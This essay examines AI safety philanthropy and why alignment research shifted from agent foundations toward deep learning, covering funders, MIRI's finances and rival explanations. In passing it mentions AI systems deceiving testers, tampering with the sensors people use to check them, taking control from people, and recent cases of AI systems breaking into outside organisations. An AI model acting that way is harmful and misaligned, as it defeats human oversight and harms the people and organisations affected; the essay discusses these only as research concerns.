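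Manifund's list of its most successful grants also includes interpretability tools, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the newsletter ChinaTalk, and an early grant to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. None of these grants was for agent foundations. Coefficient Giving has also funded ChinaTalk and Apollo, and Apollo had received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before the regrantors became involved.

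### The year of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund comes closest to a test of what a second very large donor would do. Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, started it in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to causes including AI, pandemics and better institutions. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million.

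The new money was independent of Moskovitz and Tuna, but the fund's head, Nick Beckstead, had spent years helping to choose Open Philanthropy's AI grants and had led its review of MIRI.

The Future Fund differed more in its methods than in its leadership. It gave more than 100 regrantors their own budgets, which meant that many grants did not depend on Beckstead's opinion. It also offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about when advanced AI would come and how dangerous it would be.

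FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and the field lost an expected several hundred million dollars a year. Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. The bankruptcy estate later tried to recover grants from other groups.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding. This kept projects from closing, but it also meant that Open Philanthropy, the original main funder, now judged work that had found support elsewhere. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held its own contest for essays on AI risk, with $225,000 in prizes.

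Several new funds appeared in 2023, including Lightspeed Grants and Manifund's regranting. Four of them together expected to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year, partly with money from existing donors such as Tallinn. They provided some of the same variety as the Future Fund, at a small fraction of its size.

The Future Fund has serious limits as an experiment. It lasted nine months, too short a time for its grants to change what the field studied, and its collapse coincided with the release of ChatGPT, which drew many people towards language models whoever was funding their work. The episode does show that one huge new donor can make a field more fragile, because grantees make plans that depend on the money.

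### Lightcone Commons

In 2024, Oliver Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy wouldn't support his work on Lightspeed Grants. He launched a larger version of the program in 2026. Habryka (2026) writes in *Lightcone Commons* that anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join. Donors may choose projects themselves or follow one or more evaluators, and nobody can veto another donor's grant. The platform splits shared costs in proportion to each donor's giving.

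Habryka's announcement lists these expected contributions to the first round:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave as much |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | About $300,000 together |

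On these figures, the round's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 0.25, equivalent to four equal donors. That is less concentrated than AI safety philanthropy as a whole, which has an index of about 0.37 for 2026. But Tallinn and Moskovitz supply about 60% of the money, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund is a spin-off from the Long-Term Future Fund. Caleb Parikh heads both funds and is also one of the evaluators.

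Moskovitz told Habryka in 2024 that he wanted more independent funders, and he is now paying for one. His $5 million is about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI work this year.

The evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's two best-known thinkers, as well as Mowshowitz, Habryka and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving funds. Unlike recommenders at Tallinn's fund, they don't have to consider every application, so an evaluator who understands an obscure area of mathematics can spend the whole round on it. Habryka also plans to drop a rule that applicants must win a small advance grant before evaluators consider them.

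Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors allocate on their advice, so an evaluator who directs $3 million makes $60,000. This pays for careful work and is much more than most small grantmakers offer. The fee also rewards evaluators whose taste appeals to rich donors. A theorist who is excellent at judging mathematics will earn little if no donor wants to fund mathematics.

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round. Donors have two months to send the money after they commit to their choices, so it will be some time before anyone can judge the research. Tallinn's older fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also ran a 2026 round. It planned to give $10–20 million through its main track, with recommendations due in September, and added smaller tracks on animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement. The new tracks widen the range of causes but don't change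 how much alignment theory the fund supports.

### Public and academic money

Governments have been more willing than most philanthropists to ask for theory by name.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It chose 60 grantees. It had invited researchers in computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and cryptography, as well as people who run experiments on models. These fields could help answer questions such as when a weak judge can trust the outcome of a debate between two stronger AI systems. The project has £27 million, of which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. Its other partners include Microsoft, the Australian government and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

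Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a more unusual programme called Safeguarded AI, with a planned budget of £59 million. Researchers write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what counts as safe. A powerful AI system then proposes a way to run the grid, with a proof that the chance of harm in the model stays below a stated limit. A much simpler program checks the proof, so the operators don't have to trust the AI system that wrote it.

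MIRI also sought guarantees in its work on proof-based programs, but it studied how a machine could trust its own reasoning and its successors. Safeguarded AI avoids that question by checking the machine's output. Its weak point is the model of the world, since a valid proof can't protect the grid from something the model leaves out. Sceptics doubt that anyone can write good enough models for open-ended tasks such as giving advice. Supporters answer that power, transport and medicine are important enough to start with.

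Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has a $10 million programme for foundational research on AI safety, largely at universities. Academics already have salaries and students, so a modest grant can extend their work, but they usually need results that their own discipline will publish.

Companies ask for narrower research. The AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, has over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, and emphasizes independent testing of models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. Its suggested topics include measuring risk and making openly released models safer. Because credits can't cover living expenses, the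 offer in effect excludes most theory.

### From $143,000 to $160 million

Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023, has received money from both small and large funders. Its first funding was $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors that August. It grew, won other support and later merged with Resolution, the organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026.

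Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, to neural networks. Ordinary statistics assumes that only one setting of a model's parameters fits the data best, but in neural networks many settings can produce the same behaviour.

A tiny model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. Its output is *a* × *b*, and the right answer is always zero. The model is perfect whenever either number is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. About 5.6% of all possible settings give an output within 0.01 of zero. In a second model, the error is the distance of (*a*, *b*) from (0, 0), so only one setting is perfect. Only about 0.008% of its settings have an error within 0.01, roughly 700 times fewer.

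The theory measures how quickly the acceptable region shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. If the region shrinks slowly, the solution is simple in a precise sense, and an ideal statistical learner with limited data will tend to prefer that solution. Researchers at Timaeus estimate this rate while a real network trains. Sharp changes in the rate can mark when the network learns something new, which might one day help people notice a dangerous change early. Theorists disagree about how well results for an ideal learner describe the method engineers use to train networks.

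Manifund treats the $143,000 grant to Timaeus as proof that regranting works. It calculates that if the money had bought a stake in a company, the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given away in total.

The regrantors were right that the group deserved a chance. But the calculation uses a $160 million grant to an organisation led by Irving to measure what Timaeus is worth, and Irving's reputation must explain much of the grant. It also measures a small funder's success by whether the largest funder later agrees. A regrantor judged this way would have reason to look for projects that Coefficient Giving will soon like, and would get no credit for good research that the larger funder never likes.

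Two of the four regrantors also had jobs close to the centre of the field. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd helps to run MATS, which Coefficient Giving funds. Their decisions were independent of the main funder's, but they belonged to its professional circle.

### Does the main funder now support theory?

Coefficient Giving now gives some kinds of theory more money than agent foundations ever received. Its grant to Resolution, whose purpose it describes as scaling "rigorous alignment research", is about 11 times all the research money that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. Irving brought the debate proposal to Resolution, and Timaeus brought the mathematics of neural networks. Both concern machines that learn from data, as did the theory in the 2025 call for proposals. Coefficient Giving has also funded Vanessa Kosoy's small learning-theoretic agenda, which is closer to MIRI's work.

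Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute has an initial grant of $10 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. The institute alone might double the number of full-time alignment theorists, which Arb Research put at no more than 73. A hundred mathematicians at $100,000 each would use up the initial grant within a year, and many would cost more than that, so the plan depends on further money.

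The institute's broad purpose leaves the mathematicians fairly free to choose their problems. Some may decide that the theory of neural networks is the most useful subject, while others may turn to logical uncertainty or machines that reason about themselves, which have more in common with pure mathematics.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy consulted 12 reviewers before giving MIRI $500,000. It gave Tsimerman's institute 20 times as much, 12 days after their first conversation. Richard Ngo's complaint that the funder follows prestige seems to fit, since Tsimerman has a Fields Medal and MIRI's researchers had few conventional honours. The funder could reasonably reply that a Fields Medal is strong evidence that somebody can recognise mathematical talent, and that it can't spend a year on reviews because in 2026 it expects transformative AI much sooner than it did in 2016.

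### How much do the alternatives overlap?

Many funders with different names draw on the same donors and advisers.

| Funder | Donors in common with other funders | People in common |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn also gives to Lightcone Commons and the companies' AI Safety Fund | Soares and Mowshowitz also evaluate for Lightcone Commons |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Open Philanthropy funded it directly until 2023, then matched other donors' gifts | Asya Bergal chaired it while working at Open Philanthropy |
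| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund | Habryka also worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Tallinn's fund |
| Manifund's regranting | The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund | Regrantors have included staff of Anthropic and MATS |
| UK Alignment Project | OpenAI, Microsoft and the Tactical Opportunities Fund | Irving was the institute's chief scientist and now leads Resolution |

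In 2023 Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund began to separate. Bergal stepped down as the fund's chair, or planned to, and Open Philanthropy offered to match up to $3.5 million in donations from others instead of paying the fund directly. The fund became more independent but had less money, and it then said it was short $450,000 a month.

Funders who share donors don't always make the same choices. Tallinn funds very different projects depending on which recommenders he trusts, and in recent years his grants have ranged from longevity research to legal rights for rivers. Habryka has worked with most of the funders in the table but is one of Open Philanthropy's most persistent critics.

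Grantmakers' shared backgrounds may matter more. One critic estimated that AI safety grantmaking teams employ four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate, and argued that such teams prefer research because they know how to judge it. He added that the main AI safety funders don't use written scoring rubrics, which might catch such a bias. If he is right, adding funders with similar staff will increase the amount of research but not necessarily its variety.

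### One expert funder, or many?

Scott Alexander, an evaluator for Tallinn's fund who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputed Luke Muehlhauser's claim that a shortage of grantmakers left money unspent.

Alexander posed a dilemma about Tallinn's fund, which moves millions of dollars based on temporary evaluators' simple judgements about which groups seem good and short of money. If this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and its staff shortage shouldn't matter so much. If it doesn't work, the fund does more harm than good and should stop.

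Muehlhauser's best answer was that large funders have private information. He said he knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made him doubt them, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same choices. A large funder reads confidential reports, sees past grants fail, hears from many people in the field and knows its own plans. Muehlhauser suggested that Alexander might think a group needed money when Coefficient Giving had just approved a huge grant for it.

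This is a strong argument for expertise, but it applies mainly to bad grants that a better-informed funder could have prevented, and less to good grants that the expert funder didn't make. Alexander's dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which temporary evaluators are good at adding funding to established groups but would be bad at starting new ones. Muehlhauser's team wanted more staff mainly to start new organisations.

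One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving should tell Tallinn's fund which applicants had already been promised money and which it distrusted. That would help the smaller fund avoid some mistakes. But if the smaller fund's evaluators knew Coefficient Giving's opinion of every applicant, they would probably reject many of the same people, and an applicant whom Coefficient Giving had misjudged would lose a second chance. Telling the fund about money already promised carries much less of this risk than sharing opinions.

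Speed isn't clearly an argument for a dominant funder either. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant quickly, but Manifund can also decide in days, and the Long-Term Future Fund's median response in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days. Lightcone Commons holds a round every three months and lets donors appoint people who can make grants between rounds. If the evaluators in a later round like a project, that round repays the budget of the person who funded it. Staffing is a better argument for a dominant funder, because part-time evaluators can't spend months finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet.

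The main argument against relying on one funder is that no one else can make up for its mistakes. Mowshowitz, writing for people with new AI fortunes, warned that large regranting organisations tend to be bureaucratic, conservative and worried about attracting bad applicants, and that they "make correlated mistakes". If ten independent funders each misjudge a different tenth of the field, most good projects can still find funding, but if a sole funder misjudges a tenth, the good projects it rejects cannot get funding elsewhere.

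Big mistakes also do more damage. A participant in Alexander's exchange cited the $30 million grant to OpenAI and thought that publicly explaining what had gone wrong would do more good than hiring more of the field's best people. A funder can also fail for reasons unrelated to its judgement. FTX failed because of fraud, and Good Ventures failed researchers on animal welfare when its leaders ran short of attention.

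Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, accepted much of this in October 2025. It wrote that it and Good Ventures held a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that other funders "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". It thought there were very likely valuable gaps that others could fill, and it had sometimes wished that other funders had made different bets from its own.

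In the same article, Coefficient Giving invited donors giving at least $250,000 a year to let its staff build them a portfolio of grants. Those donors could correct only the blind spots the staff already knew about, because the staff would choose the options.

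## Did evidence or influence cause the shift?

Alignment research moved towards deep learning mostly by recruiting new people. The field had about 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016 and about 300 in September 2022. Even if all of the original 20 had switched to deep learning, newcomers would make up more than 90% of the later field. So the main question is why most newcomers worked on neural networks.

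The size of the machine learning field explains part of the shift. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that at least 100,000 people do research on machine learning or AI, roughly 300 for every safety researcher. If one in a thousand of them took up alignment, they would outnumber today's alignment theorists, even by the highest estimate of 73. A field that recruits from machine learning will come to resemble it unless somebody works to prevent that.

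People who have argued about the shift offer four main explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Researchers followed the evidence | People moved after experiments began to succeed, including people with no tie to Open Philanthropy. Agent foundations declined even where it had money. |
| A few funders and advisers steered the field | The key funding decisions came before the evidence. Agent foundations lacked money, and people outside the funder's circle chose differently. |
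| People chose problems that give quick results | Researchers drifted towards easier problems whoever paid them. |
| AI companies drew the talent | Growth followed the companies' hiring and favoured subjects that help to sell products. |

All four could be partly true, and some of them reinforce each other.

### The argument that the evidence was decisive

Christiano and Amodei expected developers to get most of the way to AGI by scaling up known methods, and developers have since come much closer. One reader of Ngo's 2026 essays wrote that events had vindicated their worldview more than anyone else's predictions from that time, and that technical safety research had become surprisingly good in the past two or three years. Meanwhile, MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations. On this view, newcomers compared the two programmes and sensibly joined the one that was working.

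Going by the dates, evidence from large language models could explain the shift only among people who joined late. There was no such evidence when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two months after the estimate of 300 researchers, so it can't have caused the growth up to that point.

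There was other evidence that deep learning worked. Neural networks had transformed image recognition from 2012, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. Open Philanthropy's advisers knew machine learning well and had good reason to take these results seriously. But the results showed what AI could do, and were only weak evidence about which research would make it safe. Ngo notes that two of the early believers, Amodei and Leike, expected AGI to exist by now, which makes their view right in direction but wrong if taken literally.

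If evidence drove the shift, people with no link to Open Philanthropy should have made the same move. OpenAI's founders are one example. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates OpenAI's founding to 2015, the year before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, so Musk, Altman and their colleagues had already chosen deep learning without Open Philanthropy's money.

DeepMind's early ties were to MIRI's circle. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel at an event that Thiel and MIRI co-hosted, and one of those founders, Shane Legg, had commented early on LessWrong. Yet Legg set up a safety team that worked with learning systems rather than on MIRI's kind of research, which suggests that personal ties did not decide the team's direction. In 2019 Ngo, Leike and a colleague on that team worked on training characters in a virtual world to follow written instructions,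 using human feedback and imitation.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all ended up training language models on human feedback, but this is weaker evidence than three independent choices would be, because the same people carried the method between the companies. Leike had worked with Christiano and Amodei on the backflip experiment. Irving later took his experience with language models from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Amodei took his to Anthropic.

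A better test is to look at people who had little funding from anyone. Ngo argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that nearly all the people now producing new concepts about AGI work apart from the safety community linked to effective altruism, which has most of the money and jobs. Some of his examples, including Janus, Fiora, nostalgebraist and Cleo Nardo, study language models and have developed ideas about the personas that models adopt. Others, such as MIRI's former agent foundations team, kept to theory.

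Language models attracted independent people too, but they didn't necessarily do what the funded field did. As Ngo understands it, Janus knew that models reason better when they write out intermediate steps more than a year before the technique became common practice, but didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. The evidence can explain why people became interested in language models, but it explains less well why so many of them worked on human feedback or benchmarks.

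The reader who praised Christiano and Amodei illustrates the difficulty. When asked for specifics, the reader listed several lines of research that seemed "real", including singular learning theory, game theory for many agents, and a theory that uses causal diagrams to define what an agent is. Ngo replied that none of these had been promoted as prosaic alignment or required hands-on work with language models, and that he would count the last two as agent foundations. The reader had also praised interpretability, which does need real networks, but the list is mostly theory.

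The claim that theory produced little is also disputable. Another reader traced the field's concern with deceptive models, and with models that learn goals their trainers didn't intend, mostly to theoretical work on safety. Ngo thinks the idea that a trained system might have its own goals was so important that people no longer notice how new it was. Experimenters have since built tests around both deception and unintended goals. But the theory behind these ideas was mainly informal argument, and MIRI's mathematical results, including logical induction, have had no comparable influence on experiments.

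Some defenders of the shift think that theory had to wait for working systems to study. One pointed out that steam engines existed for more than a century before thermodynamics, the science of heat, which gave scientists real machines to measure. A critic answered that James Watt's improved engine depended on his friend Joseph Black's discovery of how much heat different substances absorb. Both were partly right about the history. Black's experiments were meant to explain heat, so they are closer to interpretability than to either MIRI's mathematics or the work of making a chatbot more helpful.

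The evidence so far can't show how useful the experimental work will be for machines more capable than people. In a discussion with Ngo, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team agreed that it is important to distinguish the achievements of safety research from good luck, and thought there had been plenty of luck. Researchers can observe that a model has not taken control from people, but Ngo objects that they can't reliably measure how close it came. He thinks a plan based on supervising each generation of models could appear to work until it failed.

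### Ngo's case that the funder shaped the field

Ngo's central claim is that what people consider to be AI alignment "has been shaped by OpenPhil's allocation of money" and by the ideas of Karnofsky, Amodei, Christiano and others around them. He argues that the rest of the field was growing explosively when Dewey judged MIRI to be about the right size, and that this left MIRI as a small niche in a field it had founded. He doesn't claim that Open Philanthropy closed MIRI down.

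He adds that OpenAI's authority on alignment depended on the respected people who chose to work with it, and that without them other alignment researchers could have disowned its approach more easily. One reader agreed about the distortion but thought that having one main funder mattered less than having one whose agenda conflicted so strongly with that of the field's founders.

The dates support Ngo's view of the early decisions, since Open Philanthropy made its choices about MIRI and OpenAI before anyone had a capable language model. They support it less for 2021, when Open Philanthropy first requested proposals for deep learning projects. GPT-3 was a year old by then, and a funder with no earlier preference might have made the same request.

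Ngo concedes that OpenAI's size and prestige might have redirected the field without Open Philanthropy. He replies that if two groups each do something harmful, each is responsible even if the other would have done it alone. This is a reasonable point about blame, but comparing budgets still cannot rule out that Open Philanthropy contributed a great deal to the shift even though its absence would have changed very little.

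After publishing his essays, Ngo received new evidence and withdrew his complaint that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describes how models improve with size. He says he didn't show the essays beforehand to most of the people he discusses, so more corrections are likely.

The most substantial criticism is Wei Dai's objection that MIRI also had a poor strategy. It is more about whether the funder chose wrongly than whether its choice mattered, since a funder can also steer a field towards something better. To answer Ngo's causal claim, a critic would have to show that the field would have developed in much the same way with different grants. One reader came close by suggesting that advancing AI was much easier than advancing alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI would inevitably make some people race to build it, so it wasn't clear that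 anyone had a much better option.

Ngo's first essay outlines later ones on the downsides of recruiting mainstream machine-learning researchers, the fear that kept people from criticising OpenAI, and how the field might repeat its mistakes. Documenting researchers who changed their subject to please a funder or an employer would strengthen his case more than further argument about the size of grants. *What just happened?* describes Ngo's own experience and several colleagues' decisions, mostly inside companies.

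### Was MIRI short of money?

If a lack of money explains the decline of agent foundations, MIRI should have been short of money when the decline happened. MIRI's own reports on its finances show that it was short in 2016 but probably not later.

| Year | Money | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Spent about $2 million | Worked on agent foundations and added a machine-learning agenda |
| 2020 | Spent $7.7 million, its most in 2019–2023 | Reported that its private programme had largely failed |
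| 2021 | Received about $20 million in two gifts | Began to reconsider its strategy |
| 2022 | Spent $5.4 million, its least in 2019–2023 | Still reconsidering |
| 2024 | Expected to spend $5.6 million | Parted with its agent foundations team |
| 2025 | Raised about $3.4 million towards a target of $6 million | Put communications and policy first |

The two 2021 gifts to MIRI came from Vitalik Buterin and an anonymous donor, whose gift was much larger. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the anonymous donor was a cryptocurrency investor who had already given about $1 million in 2017. The donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the new gift in each of the next four years and the rest in 2025.

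The yearly limit of $2.5 million stopped MIRI from doubling its staff at once. But it was still more than the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected in 2016, and it would have covered between a third and a half of MIRI's yearly spending, which ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million.

MIRI let its agent foundations team go because its leaders had lost hope in the research. It could have afforded to keep the team for some time. Earlier in 2024 it had expected its reserves to fall below two years' spending by the end of the year, but it then spent less than planned, and the last $5.6 million of the anonymous gift, about a year's spending, was about to become available. MIRI (2024) says it hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021, and partly because it scaled back its ambitions for alignment research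 while it reconsidered its strategy.

MIRI ran short of money only after the shift. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. MIRI missed its target and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, until large new donations arrived. By then most of its work was on policy and communications, so this shortage can't explain the shift away from agent foundations.

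Researchers who left MIRI could not draw on its reserves, and several had to apply for grants individually. Another critic of Open Philanthropy's grants thinks the funder has underinvested in theory badly enough to affect many promising people who would rather work on theory. If so, the shortage of money was worst for individuals, who don't appear in MIRI's accounts.

### What four to six more researchers would have changed

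The larger grant that Open Philanthropy considered in 2016 would have paid for four to six more researchers at MIRI, at $250,000 to $375,000 each per year. They would have enlarged a field of about 20 people by 20% to 30%. Six years later, when the field had 300 people, the same number of researchers would have made up only 1% to 2% of it.

The difference in money was smaller than these numbers make it seem. MIRI received $1 million less than it would have under the larger plan in the first year, enough for three or four researchers, and $250,000 less in the second, enough for about one. It mainly lost a year of growth, although two years of promised funding might have let it hire better people.

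A year could still matter if early growth compounds. Researchers train newcomers, write the papers that newcomers read and advise funders, so a few extra theorists in 2016 might have led to many more later. The table shows the size that a group of four to six extra researchers would have reached by September 2022 under three assumptions.

| Assumed growth | Extra theorists by September 2022 |
|---|---|
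| None | 4–6 |
| Every five researchers add one lasting recruit a year (20%) | 11–17 |
| The same as the whole field (about 60% a year) | 60–90 |

The last row is the most generous estimate. Theorists make up roughly 1% to 8% of the three groups that Arb Research counted in 2025. If all the extra people in that row had stayed, the share would be about 5% to 16%, and people working on interpretability and iterative alignment would still outnumber theorists by more than five to one. So this one decision can't have caused the whole shift, although it might have reduced theory from a small part of the field to a tiny one.

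MIRI's history is a reason to doubt that more money in 2016 would have led to sustained growth in agent foundations. MIRI's spending nearly quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, growing about 40% a year, but it put much of the money into private research, so it couldn't use that work to teach or attract outsiders. The whole field grew by about 60% a year partly because newcomers could find jobs, and few employers wanted agent foundations researchers. More money in 2016 would probably have had a lasting effect only if MIRI had also trained people in public and someone had kept paying them.

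A more drastic alternative would have been to spend the OpenAI grant on theory. At the cost per researcher used here, its $30 million would have paid for 80 to 120 researcher-years, or about 27 to 40 people for three years, which is more people than the entire field had in 2016. MIRI probably could not have found that many suitable people, since it had told Open Philanthropy that it would spend extra money first on a few researchers and then on prizes.

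The effect of a change in grants would also have depended on what AI companies would have funded themselves. One reader, drawing on an argument by Wei Dai, wrote that these companies have their own reasons to solve problems that everyone can see, but little reason to solve obscure ones. If that is right, a philanthropist who funds experiments on visible faults may only be speeding up work the companies would do anyway, while money for theory supports work they would be unlikely to do. A small shift in grants toward theory could therefore have been more valuable than it appears from the headcounts, but only if the theory would eventually have helped.

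### Wentworth's explanation: easy problems win

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who has lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is doing this and tries to explain how it happened.

He imagines two new researchers with the same background. Alice studies eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of making a model reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands why it is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to policy-related work. Bob studies debate. He has some small results and thinks he is making progress, so he continues and his funders continue to pay him. If this happens to enough people, most of the remaining researchers will be like Bob, whether or not his problem matters more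 than Alice's.

Wentworth thinks many people never get as far as Alice. Another imaginary newcomer, Carol, notices that a clever AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check it, so that no feedback can be trusted. She can't see where to begin and drifts back to something easier. She then justifies this, for example by saying that the easier problem will help with near-term systems, which can solve the hard one later.

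He blames recruitment most. For several years, people mainly entered the field through effective altruism clubs at universities, which in his view mostly attracted ordinary science students. He thinks progress on the hardest problems requires roughly the ability and knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate. He would recruit such people and keep them largely separate from the existing field. As evidence that they can make progress, he cites the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

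Critics have attacked both the tone and the facts. In a later LessWrong review, one reader gave the essay minus four points and said Wentworth was wrong about checkable matters, such as the technical background of people at MATS, and that the field, including agent foundations, was growing every year. This reader also thought much of what Wentworth ridicules is sensible, because people should spend more time on problems they can solve. Another reviewer gave the essay plus four and found its account of recruitment insightful, but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the hardest problem. One of ILIAD's organisers disliked the essay's contrast between the conference and everyone else, and called research on debate vitally important.

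Wentworth admits that under his model the easy problems could also be the right ones. The model therefore explains how a field can drift toward easy problems, but it doesn't show whether that drift is a mistake.

A preference for quick results doesn't by itself predict a drift towards experiments, because mathematicians also favour problems they can make progress on easily. Ngo notes that reinforcement learning theorists long concentrated on problems so small that a table could list every situation, since these were easier to prove things about. Rif Saurous, who was a graduate student at MIT around 2000, told Ngo that his lab could never reproduce Yann LeCun's neural network results. Its members turned to methods that had better theory and were easier to train, and they took each advantage as a reason to trust the other. In alignment, experiments became the easiest way to get publishable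 results only after language models gave everyone something to experiment on. The preference for quick results therefore explains the shift only in combination with the success of deep learning.

MIRI fits Wentworth's model surprisingly well. It had enough money to keep working on hard problems, but its leaders gave up and moved to policy, as Alice does in the model. According to a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind must be doomed. That isn't a finding about the research itself, but it probably discouraged people who might have tried again with different methods.

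The experience of a small group in Prague that works on alignment in systems of many interacting parts offers support for both Wentworth and Ngo. A member replied to Ngo that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as letting them use a scratchpad. It published none of them, for fear of speeding up AI, and continued working on a theory of agents composed of other agents. It then had trouble keeping people and finding money. He thinks it would have grown and become better known if it had done the opposite. Its funding has increased since the start of 2026. One group's account can't show how common this was, and the group might have struggled for ordinary reasons.

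A proper test would follow people who started on hard problems and record why they stopped. Nobody seems to have done this. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier index of the field, says that researchers lack common knowledge of what others have abandoned and why.

### Did the AI companies draw the talent?

The companies' influence is easiest to see after 2022. They now employ most of the people in the largest groups that Arb Research counted, and they can offer pay and access to models that no philanthropist can match. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essays said he could very likely earn ten times as much in a job making AI more capable.

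In the early years AI companies had much less pull. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, he found that most of the researchers he met regarded the company's talk of AGI as an eccentricity. The safety team had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without a conventional background in machine learning. Some years later OpenAI's scalable alignment team still had only about seven researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says OpenAI would have loved to hire more, but there were too few strong candidates. Hiring on this scale can't explain how the field grew to 300 people by 2022, although the prospect of a job at such a company may already have influenced what students learned.

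Companies could also choose between rival theories of alignment. Wentworth imagines a chief executive, Sam, who consults Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view implies that Sam shouldn't race to build AGI, while Paul's, on a loose reading, might sometimes permit it. Sam adopts Paul's view as company policy, and his staff pass on a version even more favorable to racing. Wentworth is guessing about motives, but the result could be the same if Sam were sincere. A company that accepted the less convenient theory would have had to stop, so the theory that companies teach their employees will tend to be one that lets them continue.

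An essay in Reboot finds nothing wrong with AI companies selling products, but argues that their need for customers raises doubts about whether their approaches to alignment are suited to averting catastrophe. Ngo gives the example of Anthropic's early work on a "harmless" assistant, which was largely about matters such as gender bias and offensive text. He regards much of it as political control, while others would call it ordinary care for customers. Either way, it widened the meaning of alignment, and some of the field's apparent growth comes from counting people who would have done similar work under another name.

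The explanation that AI companies drove the shift fits the timing of recent growth and the kind of work that grew most. It does not explain the period when Open Philanthropy made its main decisions about MIRI. The companies' influence is also hard to separate from Open Philanthropy's, because the funder's former advisers helped build the companies' research programmes.

### What researchers say about their reasons

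No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers why they chose their research topics and who was paying them at the time, so the testimony comes from individuals who chose to speak.

Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he first joined OpenAI. He dismissed agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety and took it up only about two years ago, after he had seen the companies from inside. He acknowledges that readers could now accuse him of promoting his own field. He also complains that Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and most of the others who have influenced AI safety have never published a full account of what they got right and wrong.

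Other people have changed their minds because of how models behave. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough. In January David Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. He is a programme director at the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, which relies on mathematical proof, so his employer's agenda can hardly explain the change. Both men changed their minds before this year's cases of AI systems breaking into outside organisations.

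However, these examples come from 2025 and 2026 and concern how hard alignment is, so they can't show why somebody chose interpretability over decision theory in 2018.

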